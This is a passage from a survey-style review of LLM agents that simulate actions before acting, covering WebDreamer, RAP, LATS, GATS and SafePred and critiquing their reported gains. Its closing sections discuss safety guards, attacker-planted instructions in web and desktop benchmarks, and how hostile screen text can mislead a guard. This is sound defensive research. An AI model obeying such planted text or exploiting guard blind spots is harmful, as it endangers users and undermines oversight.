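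More checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo did best with two checks, and GPT-5 lost nearly all its gain with 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's history with simulated results and change how it behaves. Selection error could also explain the decline. If the simulator wrongly approves 10% of bad purchases and its errors are independent, an agent that keeps proposing bad purchases has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved in ten checks and a more than 99% chance in 50.

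A simulator can also help an agent choose among several candidates. The survey by Li and colleagues describes SWE-World, which predicts test reports for several possible fixes to a program and selects the fix with the best report before running the real tests. FOREAGENT, an agent that builds machine-learning systems, predicts which of two solutions will perform better and, if it is confident enough, runs only that one. Because it ranks the solutions without describing either outcome, it is a form of re-ranking rather than simulation.

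### Learning the facts that decide the choice

If a choice depends on one fact that the simulator gets wrong, the scaffold can try to supply that fact. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) describes LWM-Planner, an agent that collects such facts from its own experience. After each attempt at a task, a language model extracts short statements from the record, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The scaffold keeps the statements that pass a simple check for consistency with its predictions and adds them to the prompts for the policy, the simulator and the evaluator. The agent can therefore improve without any change to the model's weights.

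The planner searches a few steps ahead, with *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* giving a depth of three as an example. At the end of each simulated path, the model estimates the value of everything that would follow. For a single step, an action's value is

Q = r′ − λ + γ · V(o′),

where r′ is the predicted immediate reward, λ a small cost for every step, V(o′) the estimated value of the predicted next observation, and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

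A single fact can change the agent's choice. In FrozenLake, one of the test games, the player has to cross a grid of ice without falling into a hole. Suppose λ is 0.05, γ is 0.9, and two neighbouring squares look equally close to the goal, each with an estimated value of 0.8. Moving to either square is then worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. But on an earlier attempt, it fell into a hole on the left-hand square. If the prompt includes that fact, the simulator predicts that moving left ends the game with no reward, and the value of that move drops to −0.05. The fact helps only if the hole is still in the same place.

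In an earlier version of the work, *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (2025), Holt and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for improving the simulator. If δ is its error on a single step, the worst-case loss from acting on its predictions includes a term proportional to

δ / (1 − γ)².

The formula multiplies the error by 4 when γ is 0.5 and by 100 when γ is 0.9, so an agent that gives more weight to the distant future needs a more accurate simulator to get the same guarantee. Since the formula describes the worst case, actual losses may be much smaller. The 2026 version uses the theory only as motivation and doesn't claim a formal guarantee.

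Holt and colleagues tested LWM-Planner on versions of FrozenLake, a small crafting game and the household tasks of ALFWorld. It earned more reward over time than ReAct, Reflexion and agents that searched without facts from experience. Holt and colleagues conclude that extra search helps most when the agent has compact facts of this kind to guide it. All three environments have fixed rules and allow repeated attempts, which makes such facts easier to collect than on a live website.

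### When the agent decides whether to simulate

In all the systems described so far, the scaffold determines when to simulate and how to use the result. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) left both decisions to the agent. At each step, the agent could either act for real or first try an action in a simulator and see the outcome.

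One experiment tested nine models that can process images on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, finding the way through a building, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always right. The experiment therefore measures how well agents use correct predictions, not how well language models simulate.

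| Agent | Tasks with at least one simulation | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

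Six of the nine agents did worse with a perfect simulator available, and the two GPT-5 models improved by only one or two points. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task and lost the most. GPT-5 did better in some games. Its success rate in the frozen lake game rose from 77% to 89%.

When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell even further on every kind of task. Tasks with more simulations also tended to end in failure. The extra simulations may not have caused these failures, because an agent that is already stuck has more reason to simulate. But the records often showed agents repeatedly simulating and replanning without making progress.

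The experiment may exaggerate the harm because the published algorithm counts simulated and real steps towards the same limit. An agent that simulates a lot has fewer steps left for the task itself, so some of the losses may come from this shortage and not from confusion about the results. A real agent with a fixed budget of time or money would face the same constraint.

Qian and colleagues also tested agents on questions about images, such as how objects are arranged in a room. Here the simulator was Wan2.1, a video-generation model that produced pictures of what the agent asked to see. Apart from the two Llama models, the agents used it for fewer than 10% of the questions, and average accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. GPT-5 never used it, yet its score on each of the four question sets differed by about a point with and without access to it, so changes of that size are probably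 noise.

The agents often used the simulator to confirm a guess. If an agent guessed wrong about an image, it could ask for a picture that matched the guess, receive a plausible one and become more confident. Qian and colleagues recommend that agents instead propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare the results, as WebDreamer's scaffold makes the model do. They didn't test this, but it fits Chae and colleagues' experiment with map tasks, in which choosing among several simulated actions worked much better than revising a single one.

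## How much of the gain comes from the search?

An agent that searches usually differs from its baseline in several ways. Reasoning via Planning (RAP), for example, makes more model calls than chain of thought, writes out the state after every move, scores its steps and can return to an earlier one. If it solves more problems, any of these could be the reason.

| Possible source of a gain | How it could help | Comparison that would isolate it |
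|---|---|---|
| More samples | One of many attempts is more likely to be right | Give the baseline as many model calls |
| Written-out states | The model doesn't have to work out the situation from a list of past actions | Run the same search with and without predicted states |
| A better evaluator | The agent recognises a good candidate when it has one | Keep the candidates and change only the scores |
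| Outside feedback | Test results, web pages or rewards supply information that the model lacks | Withhold the feedback and keep everything else |
| The search algorithm | The agent spends its calls on promising branches | Keep the calls and the evaluator, and change only the order of exploration |

Few published experiments change only one of these, but many of them rule out at least one explanation.

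### Ten trials against ten samples

The simplest way to use more samples is self-consistency, in which the model writes several chains of thought and the program returns the most common answer. Hao and colleagues compared it with RAP on GSM8K's grade-school problems, using LLaMA-33B. They also tested least-to-most prompting, in which the model splits a problem into all its sub-questions at once and then answers them in order.

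| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 29.4% |
| Chain of thought, most common of ten answers | 46.8% |
| Least-to-most, one attempt | 25.5% |
| Least-to-most, most common of ten answers | 42.5% |
| RAP, one trial | 40.0% |
| RAP, ten trials, best path | 48.6% |
| RAP, ten trials, answers combined | 51.6% |

The best version of RAP beats a single chain of thought by 22 percentage points, but sampling ten chains and taking a vote gains 17. That leaves about five points for everything else RAP does. If RAP returns its single best path instead of combining answers, its lead over the vote shrinks to less than two points.

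With only one trial, RAP scores 14.5 points higher than least-to-most prompting, which also works through sub-questions. It does well because it compares several sub-questions at every step and keeps the one with the highest reward. With no earlier trials to draw on, this amounts to re-ranking one step at a time. Nine more trials, in which the tree search can return to other branches, add another 8.6 points.

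RAP beat self-consistency at every number of trials or samples that Hao and colleagues tested, but a trial takes much more computation than a sample. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model proposes four sub-questions at each. A single trial then needs 16 sub-questions and 16 answers, plus the queries that score them, while a chain of thought has four steps. Ten trials could take as much computation as 40 chains or more, although later trials reuse parts of the tree. The experiment doesn't show whether a vote among 40 chains would have matched ten trials of RAP.

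### Search without a useful score

Hao and colleagues also ran RAP in Blocksworld with different combinations of three rewards: the likelihood of the move, the goal count and the model's self-evaluation.

| Rewards used | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, goal count and self-evaluation | 0.91 |
| Likelihood and goal count (the main version) | 0.88 |
| Likelihood only | 0.46 |
| Goal count only | 0.21 |
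| Self-evaluation only | 0.14 |
| None | 0.02 |

The version without rewards keeps the tree search, the predicted states and the list of legal moves, but solves almost none of the problems. The main version's success rate of 0.88 matches RAP's result on four-move problems with 20 trials, so the ablation probably used those problems. Chain of thought also had a success rate of 0.02 on them. So predicted states and search seem to help only when the program has a way to tell good states from bad ones.

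The result for likelihood alone is more favourable to RAP. This reward uses only the likelihood the model assigns to each move, which also guides a chain of thought. RAP still solved 0.46 of the problems with it, while chain of thought solved 0.07 even when only one of ten attempts had to be correct. The difference must come from some combination of the written-out states, the list of legal moves and the search. Hao and colleagues report no version that removes only the predicted states, so it is unknown how much each contributes.

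Their second ablation covers the first 300 GSM8K problems, where the rewards include agreement among sampled answers.

| Rewards used | One trial | Ten trials | Ten trials, answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 35.0% | 44.7% | 49.0% |
| Agreement and self-evaluation | 41.0% | 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Agreement and likelihood | 37.3% | 42.3% | 44.3% |

Self-evaluation adds six points with one trial, but with ten trials it adds only one solved problem. More trials apparently made up for a weaker evaluator here. Adding likelihood helps with one trial but hurts with ten, as one would expect from selection error. The differences in some columns amount to a handful of problems, so they are only suggestive.

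### When the search learns that it is right

Zhou and colleagues ran more detailed ablations of Language Agent Tree Search (LATS) on 100 questions from HotPotQA, each of which requires facts from at least two Wikipedia articles. The agent used GPT-3.5 and could search Wikipedia. Most versions of LATS made up to 50 attempts and considered five actions at each step.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
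| ReAct, one attempt | 0.32 |
| ReAct, best of 250 attempts | 0.42 |
| LATS without the model's scores | 0.37 |
| LATS with depth-first search | 0.42 |
| LATS with one action per step | 0.48 |
| LATS without reflection | 0.58 |
| LATS in full | 0.63 |

These figures depend on oracle feedback. The environment gave the agent a right-or-wrong signal for each answer it submitted, and the search stopped at the first correct one. A score of 0.63 therefore means that the agent found the right answer to 63 of the 100 questions at some point in its attempts. In ordinary use, it would also have to pick out the right answer from its wrong ones.

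Oracle feedback can make even blind guessing look effective. If an agent has a 5% chance of guessing right on each independent attempt, it has a 92% chance of finding the right answer within 50 attempts. Without the oracle, it would have no way to tell which of its 50 answers to give.

Zhou and colleagues used the same oracle setting for their baselines, so it can't by itself explain why LATS did better than ReAct. The number of attempts can't either, since going from one ReAct attempt to 250 raised the score by only ten points, which suggests that the agent kept making the same mistakes. Zhou and colleagues match 250 ReAct attempts to LATS because LATS makes 50 attempts with five actions per step. The two don't use the same amount of compute, however, since LATS also scores every page and writes notes on its failures.

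Removing the model's scores hurts performance most. LATS then does worse than 250 ReAct attempts, much as RAP did without its rewards. Replacing Monte Carlo tree search with depth-first search lowers performance by 21 points. This is fairly good evidence that the algorithm matters, because the evaluator and the number of sampled nodes stay the same. But depth-first search is a weak alternative, since an early mistake can use up much of its budget.

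Reflection makes a smaller difference of five questions out of 100, which could be chance, since the standard error for a score near 0.6 is about five points. Scores also vary between the paper's tables. LATS scores 0.63 in some and 0.61 in another, and Tree of Thoughts with Wikipedia access scores 0.39 in one and 0.49 in another, apparently with the same settings.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the search methods of RAP and Tree of Thoughts access to Wikipedia and counted the tokens each used on the questions it solved. RAP scored 0.54 with about 176,500 tokens per solved question, and LATS scored 0.63 with about 173,300. Token use is closer to equal here than in the comparison with ReAct. However, LATS also used reflection, and without it LATS solved four more questions than RAP.

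The version of LATS that reasoned only from the model's memory scored 0.62, almost the same as the version that could look things up in Wikipedia. Combining the two raised the score to 0.71, presumably because they fail on different questions. Zhou and colleagues didn't run LATS without the oracle, so it isn't clear how much of its advantage would remain if the agent had to decide for itself when to stop.

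### Search and test results in programming

Programming experiments can roughly separate the effect of search from that of outside feedback. The model wrote its own tests, so the search received real information from running the code but no oracle feedback. Zhou and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python problems. The table gives the share of problems solved with GPT-3.5.

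| Method | Searches a tree | Sees test results | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | No | No | 46.9% | 54.9% |
| RAP | Yes | No | 63.1% | 71.4% |
| Reflexion | No | Yes | 68.1% | 70.0% |
| LATS | Yes | Yes | 83.8% | 81.1% |

On HumanEval, search without test results adds 16 points over chain of thought, test results without search add 21, and the combination adds 37. The combined gain equals the sum of the two, so search and feedback may solve different problems. On MBPP, search adds 16.5 points and test results add 15, but the combination adds only 26, so the gains overlap more.

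This is at best a rough estimate, because the four methods differ in other ways. RAP and LATS both produce more candidate programs than chain of thought, so the "search" gain includes the benefit of extra samples. Reflexion and LATS also write notes on their failures, which is separate from running tests.

### Web actions with and without predictions

The most useful comparison for WebDreamer is between scoring an action's predicted result and scoring the action alone, which Gu and colleagues tested on the shopping tasks of VisualWebArena. The reactive agent completed 21.1% of the tasks, an agent that re-ranked actions without simulating their results completed 22.8%, and WebDreamer completed 29.8%. Without the step that filters out irrelevant actions, WebDreamer completed 27.2%.

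The percentages are consistent with 114 tasks, which would mean that WebDreamer completed ten more tasks than the reactive agent, two because of re-ranking and eight because of simulation. The same paper's main results give lower scores on what appear to be the same tasks, 19.3% for the reactive agent and 26.3% for WebDreamer. WebDreamer's score therefore varied by about four tasks between runs, which is half the gain from simulation.

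WebDreamer also made more model calls than the re-ranking version, which skipped the simulation queries. Some of its advantage may come from giving the evaluator more text, whether or not that text predicts the page accurately. One could test this by having the model write a comment of the same length on each action without predicting the page. Gu and colleagues didn't include such a version.

The similar comparisons described earlier had mixed results. Chae and colleagues' agent completed eight more of 200 WebArena tasks when its evaluator was given predictions from a trained model, while Nguyen and colleagues found no clear benefit on desktop software. Predicted states seem to help in some web experiments, but only by a few tasks per hundred.

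In an earlier version of their paper, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o write its predictions as descriptions of the changes, full HTML or the page's accessibility tree. On 100 shopping tasks, the three formats worked about equally well when the agent simulated one or two steps. With three steps, descriptions of changes did worse than the reactive agent.

The same edition also breaks down the results on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks by difficulty.

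| Difficulty | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Search with real interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28.8% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Medium | 16.4% | 24.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |

Both agents gained the most percentage points on easy tasks and the fewest on hard ones, which take more steps and so should benefit most from planning far ahead. This suggests that the agents often gain from comparing a few alternatives and avoiding a careless click, and less often from finding a long sequence of actions that a reactive agent would miss.

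WebDreamer provides little evidence about tree search because, with a horizon of one, it builds no tree. Koh and colleagues' agent, which searches private working copies of websites, provides better evidence. Its tree search reached a 37% success rate, while re-ranking complete attempts with the same evaluator levelled off at about 30%. More attempts and a good evaluator don't seem to explain that difference, but this agent observed outcomes on the websites instead of simulating them with a language model.

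### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, studied the evaluator and the search method separately. They kept the policy fixed, so every candidate came from CodeLlama-13B, an open model for writing code. They then combined several evaluators with three ways of using the scores:

- *Re-ranking.* The model writes five complete programs, and the evaluator picks the best.
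- *Iterative correction.* The evaluator picks the best program and the model revises it, for up to ten rounds.
- *Tree search.* The model builds the program one line or clause at a time. To score a new step, it finishes the program in several ways, and the step receives the highest score among the finished versions.

Chen and colleagues had the model turn English questions into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. They used 400 questions from the Spider dataset and 300 from Bird, a harder dataset. They also had the model solve 500 GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs.

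They began with an artificial evaluator whose accuracy they could set. It compared each candidate program's result with the correct answer to compute a true score between 0 and 1. With a chosen probability, say 0.9, it returned this score. Otherwise it returned 1 minus the score, so a perfect program received 0.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when the evaluator's accuracy was set to 0.8 or lower, but it improved sharply at 0.9 and overtook both. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the evaluator made no mistakes. On the SQL tasks, every method needed an accuracy of about 80% just to beat the first program the model would write without planning.

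A hypothetical example shows why such high accuracy is necessary. Suppose one of five candidates is right and the evaluator judges each candidate correctly 90% of the time. A wrong candidate often gets a good score by mistake, so the agent picks the right one only about 75% of the time. At 80% accuracy, this falls to about 55%. Re-ranking makes this choice once. If a search must make it three times in a row without backtracking, it succeeds about 42% of the time with the better evaluator and 17% with the worse one. A real tree search can return to other branches, but only if the evaluator's scores eventually lead it back.

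Chen and colleagues then replaced the artificial evaluator with language models, which scored a program by their probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether it was correct. In some versions, the evaluator could also see whether the program ran and what it returned. An evaluator's accuracy is how often it gives the correct program in a pair the higher score, so guessing would get 50%. The table gives the results on Spider, where a single attempt without planning scored 62.3%.

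| Evaluator | Evaluator's accuracy | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 56.2% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B | 69.7% | 61.5% | 51.7% | 56.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B, sees results | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5, sees results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, sees results | 88.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
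| Perfect evaluator | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

When the evaluators didn't see the results of running the query, the agent did worse than a single attempt with every evaluator, whichever method it used. Showing the fine-tuned evaluator those results raised the re-ranking score by almost nine points. Tree search scored lower than re-ranking with all six real evaluators and about five points higher with the perfect evaluator.

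Much of the benefit of outside feedback came from simply checking whether each query ran. Chen and colleagues looked at 50 pairs of Bird queries that CodeLlama-13B had ranked wrongly, and in half of them the query it ranked higher didn't run. Giving such queries a score of zero raised the model's accuracy on Bird from 49% to 79%.

On the other two datasets, tree search was never significantly better than re-ranking. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and access to results, tree search scored 22.7% on Bird against 22.3% for re-ranking, and 51% on GSM8K against 47.6%. Tree search was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 100 of the 500 GSM8K problems. On Bird, re-ranking with such evaluators took 16 to 18 seconds per question, while tree search took more than 260.

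The evaluator caused most of the failures on Spider. With the best evaluator, re-ranking correctly answered 28 questions that tree search got wrong. In 17 of these cases the evaluator had preferred a wrong query, and in 11 the search had ended before finding the right one. Iterative correction lost 37 questions, and for 15 of them it had found the correct query and then replaced it with a worse one.

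Tree search can fail even with a perfect evaluator. On Bird, iterative correction with such an evaluator solved 25 questions that tree search missed. In 12 of those, several partial programs had the same score and tree search chose the wrong one. Early in a search, before the model has written any correct program, every step may score zero, so the scores can't guide the search.

The 90% threshold comes from one fairly weak policy and models that are now old, so it may differ for other systems. In the study's tree search, the model "simulates" by finishing a program, and the next state is just the text with another line added, so no environment is simulated. The results therefore apply most directly to methods such as Tree of Thoughts. They also fit RAP's Blocksworld results, where the search worked well with a reward that counted goal conditions exactly and badly without it.

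The comparison also gives tree search much more computing time than re-ranking. In the time tree search needed for one question, re-ranking could have chosen among 50 to 100 programs instead of five. Whether that would have helped depends on the evaluator, because a larger pool also makes selection errors more likely.

### Planning with exact rules

Williams and Nowicki (2026) claim in *GATS* that a planner can beat LATS without calling a language model during the search. GATS, or graph-augmented tree search, predicts the effects of actions with a three-layer simulator. The first layer contains exact rules, which list the conditions an action requires and the facts it adds or removes. If no rule covers an action, the program looks up what usually happened in past executions. It prompts a language model only if that fails too, and it stores the reply for later use.

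The test used 100 artificial planning tasks with dead ends, misleading paths and resources that the agent could waste. ReAct and LATS ran on Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta. The budget is the number of evaluations the search may make before choosing an action.

| Method | Tasks solved | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 64.0% | 13 |
| LATS, budget 5 | 70.7% | 17 |
| LATS, budget 10 | 92.0% | 37 |
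| GATS, budget 5 | 84.0% | 0 |
| GATS, budget 10 | 100.0% | 0 |
| Greedy planner with exact rules | 100.0% | 0 |

The results support a much narrower claim than the headline one, because GATS used exact rules to answer every query it made while planning. The experiment therefore never tested the language model as a simulator. When Williams and Nowicki removed the rules, GATS still solved every task, but they had already filled the second layer with records of the same actions. The estimate that a language model would handle about 10% of predictions in open-ended use is a projection.

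The rules also provide a nearly perfect evaluator. GATS scores a state as 10 / (d + 1), where d is the smallest number of steps from that state to the goal, which an ordinary program calculates from the rules. A state two steps from the goal scores 3.3, one four steps away scores 2, and a dead end scores 0. An agent that always moves to the state with the highest score will follow a shortest path.

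The search then needs to do little more than evaluate each available action once. This explains why GATS solved no tasks with a budget of one, 84% with five and all with ten. The greedy planner in the last row, which takes the best-valued action, did equally well. The experiment shows that exact rules work better than a small language model's judgement when someone can write the rules down. The same is true of the code-based simulators described earlier.

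GATS would have more trouble in an environment without such rules. It gives every prediction from the language model a confidence of 0.5, regardless of how reliable the model is on that kind of action. For predictions from past executions, confidence depends only on how often the agent has tried the action, so an action that succeeded in only six of ten tries would get full confidence.

The comparison between ReAct and LATS in the same table also lacks a control for the number of model calls. LATS with the larger budget made almost three times as many calls as ReAct. If ReAct had made three independent attempts at each task, at least one would have succeeded about 95% of the time, and the exact rules could have been used to identify it. ReAct's failures probably cluster on the harder tasks, so the true figure would be lower, but repeated attempts might have come close to LATS's 92%.

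### Models that reason before they answer

The experiments by Hao, Zhou, Gu, Chen and their colleagues used models that predate current reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A reasoning model can try a step, detect that it fails and go back within one reply. It can also keep track of the state without a scaffold in Blocksworld or the Game of 24, where the whole state fits into a line of text. The old baselines couldn't do this reliably, so the large gains of RAP and Tree of Thoughts over chain of thought are a poor guide to what the same scaffolds would add today.

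Better reasoning could also make search more useful by providing the accurate evaluator that tree search needs. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest evaluator that Chen and colleagues measured, picked the right program 94% of the time on GSM8K, which is above their threshold. On the SQL datasets, its accuracy was 76% without seeing any execution results. They never ran a search with it because of its cost. However, a model that judges programs better will usually write better ones too, which leaves fewer mistakes for the search to correct.

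The limited evidence on GPT-5, which does reason before answering, suggests small gains. GPT-5 gained one point from a perfect simulator in Qian and colleagues' experiment, and at most three points from checking purchases in Li and colleagues' WebShop experiment. Neither experiment used tree search, and Qian and colleagues let the agent choose not to simulate. On desktop tasks, Nguyen and colleagues' agent improved far more from switching to a newer model than from any simulator.

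A fair test would hold the total computation constant. If a search makes 40 calls of 500 tokens each, the same 20,000 tokens could instead produce 40 short answers and a vote, or one answer after much longer reasoning. The search is worth its complexity only if it beats both. RAP's GSM8K experiment compares search with voting but measures computation in trials instead of tokens, and none of the experiments by Hao, Zhou, Gu, Chen or Williams and their co-authors tests a single answer with longer reasoning.

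## Does simulating before acting make an agent safer?

Simulation could make an agent safer even if it adds little to the success rate, because the agent gets a prediction of what an action will do while it can still decide against it. The prediction helps only if it includes the harm and the agent, another program or a person responds to it.

### Fewer trials on the real site

The case that simulation makes an agent safer is strongest when the alternative is search with real interaction, which took more than twice as many real steps per task as WebDreamer. Each real step WebDreamer avoids is one less chance to post a comment or place an order by accident.

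WebDreamer has no such advantage over a reactive agent, which takes about as few steps. Adding a simulator to a reactive agent can therefore make it safer only by improving its choices. The number of steps is also a poor measure of risk, since an agent can read 20 pages harmlessly and then do lasting damage with one click. Gu and colleagues report how many steps each agent took, but not how many of those steps had lasting effects.

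### Reading a prediction before the click

Before the agent acts, WebDreamer's simulator describes what each possible action would do. A person could read these descriptions, or a program could search them for phrases such as "order confirmed" and ask the user for permission if it finds one.

A model's free-form reasoning can also include the consequences of a click, but it may omit the one that matters. WebDreamer's scaffold has the model predict the result of every action that passes its filter. After the click, a developer can compare the prediction with the real page and learn which kinds of action the simulator gets wrong. The scaffold also passes the prediction to the evaluator, so a developer can edit the prediction, for example by replacing "the order goes through" with "a summary appears", and see whether the score changes.

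Along with the prediction, the evaluator receives the user's request, the earlier actions and a screenshot of the current page, so it might give a button a high score because of its label, regardless of the prediction. It writes out its reasoning before the score, but that reasoning is free-form too. The proposal step is just as opaque, because a person can read the candidate actions but can't tell why the model left out a safer one.

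A wrong prediction can also mislead a human reviewer, who may approve a click more readily after reading that it is harmless than after seeing only the button.

Omissions are harder to notice than errors. Li and colleagues point out that free-form language does little to ensure that a predicted state is complete or consistent, while a structured record is easier to verify. If a description doesn't mention a charge, the reader can't tell whether there is none or the simulator left it out. A form with required entries for payments, messages sent and data deleted would at least make the model fill in each one, even if only with "unknown".

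The amount of text is also a practical problem. An agent that takes five real steps, considers five candidate actions at each step and makes three predictions for each action produces 75 descriptions per task. Few users would read them all, so a program would have to do most of the checking.

### Side effects are missing from the score

WebDreamer's evaluator rates only progress on the user's task. It has no term for harm or for anything else the action might change. The other agents' evaluators similarly measure progress or success.

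Suppose a user wants to send one order to a new address. One button changes the address for that order, and another changes it for all future orders too. Both predicted pages show the right address for the order, so both actions score 1.0 and the agent has no reason to prefer the button that changes only that order.

A designer could subtract a penalty for side effects:

score = V(s′) − λ · C(s′),

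where V(s′) is the usual score for the predicted state, C(s′) an estimate of the harm in that state, and λ the weight of the harm. If λ is 0.5 and C is 0 for the first button and 0.6 for the second, the scores become 1.0 and 0.7, and the agent chooses the first.

Simulating an action first can prevent a harmful side effect only if the prediction mentions it. WebDreamer prompts its simulator to describe changes to the web page, so the prediction may leave out an email sent to another person or a changed account setting. Even a broader prompt might not help much, since the 2026 frontier models were weakest at predicting effects that aren't stated in the action. The search would also tend to favour actions whose harm the simulator underestimates, for the same reason that it favours those whose benefits the simulator overestimates.

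### The same mistake in every role

An agent could catch a dangerous action when proposing, simulating or scoring it. If each step independently missed the danger 20% of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if one language model performs all three steps, the same false belief could make them all miss the danger, up to 20% of the time.

A shared bias, such as a tendency to trust official-looking pages, would also make the written record look consistent, and a reader could mistake that consistency for evidence that the choice was sound.

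Using a different model as the policy, simulator or evaluator should make the check more independent, though models trained on similar text may share some errors. The check is fully separate only if that model also receives different information. In WebDreamer, all three roles receive a screenshot of the page, so misleading text planted there reaches all of them, and the simulator may repeat it as a prediction.

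### A guard that predicts consequences

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether predicted outcomes can help stop risky actions on a computer. In the motivating example, an agent setting up a programming project changes the computer's main Python installation to make the code run. The code then runs, but other software that depends on the old version breaks. A guard that judges only the current screen and the proposed action would probably allow the change.

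SafePred adds a second model that checks each action before the agent carries it out:

1. The agent, which runs on GPT-4o, proposes one action.
2. The guard model receives the action, a text version of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, recent steps and a list of written safety policies.
3. The guard predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect, including whether the action would be hard to undo. It summarises the longer-term effect directly, without simulating each later step.
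4. It lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule converts this list into a risk score.
5. If the risk is low enough, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard explains the problem and suggests an alternative, and the agent revises its plan and tries again.

In one test, the agent was about to include a made-up administrator password in a command. The guard predicted that the password could later appear in logs or shared files. After this warning, the agent stopped at the password prompt and waited for a person to type the password.

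The guard writes its prediction and then its verdict in the same reply. The prediction may well influence the verdict, but the scaffold has no separate scoring step where this could be tested.

The main experiments used Qwen3-Max as the guard. OS-Harm contains desktop tasks in which the agent may make a harmful mistake or follow instructions that an attacker has planted. WASP contains web tasks with planted instructions. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety policies and the share it completed.

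| Protection | OS-Harm, policies followed | OS-Harm, completed | WASP, policies followed | WASP, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Policies in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard, no prediction | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

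SafePred did best on every measure, but it was only slightly safer than the best alternative. The percentages are consistent with 100 OS-Harm tasks and 84 WASP tasks. On those counts, SafePred prevented violations in four more OS-Harm tasks than a general safety prompt, and in four more WASP tasks than HarmonyGuard, a guard that judges actions without predicting their results.

The larger difference is in completed tasks. A safety prompt made the agent more cautious, but it completed fewer tasks, whereas it completed more with SafePred. Some of this improvement probably comes from SafePred's advice rather than its predictions, because it suggests alternatives and one of its policies requires the agent to stay on task.

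Chen and colleagues also looked at 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, where prediction should help most. The unprotected agent followed the policies in 41 of them and completed ten. With either SafePred or the general safety prompt, the agent followed the policies in all 44, but with the safety prompt it completed only one. The paper lists SafePred's completion rate on these tasks as 35%, which is its rate on all 100 tasks. The paper's other figures imply 25%, or 11 of the 44.

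The ablations on these 44 tasks are the most direct test of the predictions. The agent followed the policies in 41 tasks without the long-term prediction and in 42 without the short-term prediction. This suggests that prediction helps, but the difference is only two or three tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

The tests also favour the guard because its safety policies came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks. In ordinary use, someone would have to write the policies without knowing which risks would arise.

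### False alarms, missed risks and cost

To compare guards step by step, Chen and colleagues had each one label the actions in recorded WASP tasks as safe or unsafe.

| Guard | Predicts outcomes | Labels correct | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | No | 78.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | No | 89.4% | 2.5% |
| HarmonyGuard | No | 89.5% | 5.2% |
| SafePred | Yes | 90.6% | 4.5% |

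SafePred's accuracy is only about one percentage point higher than that of two guards that don't predict outcomes, and one of those guards raised fewer false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, an agent that takes 20 safe actions has a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

The paper doesn't report what share of the unsafe actions each guard caught, and accuracy is a poor substitute. If 90% of the actions were safe, a guard that approved everything would be 90% accurate while catching no unsafe ones. In that case, SafePred's figures would mean that it caught about 47% of the unsafe actions. If 80% of the actions were safe, it would have caught about 71%.

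The guard nearly doubled average token use on OS-Harm, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and roughly tripled the average delay, from 78.5 to 232.6 (presumably seconds per task). HarmonyGuard caused a similar delay but used fewer tokens, about 159,000.

A smaller guard, SafePred-8B, didn't save many tokens, using about 224,000. With it, the agent followed the policies in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks, slightly less often than with the general safety prompt. The guard's training examples also came from OS-Harm, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

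SafePred's main failure was treating hostile text on the screen as an ordinary warning. The guard reads the same screen as the agent, so it sees that text even if it is a separate model. The guard still kept the agent within the policies in 82 of the 84 WASP tasks, which shows that it can be useful anyway.

### The dispute over readable plans

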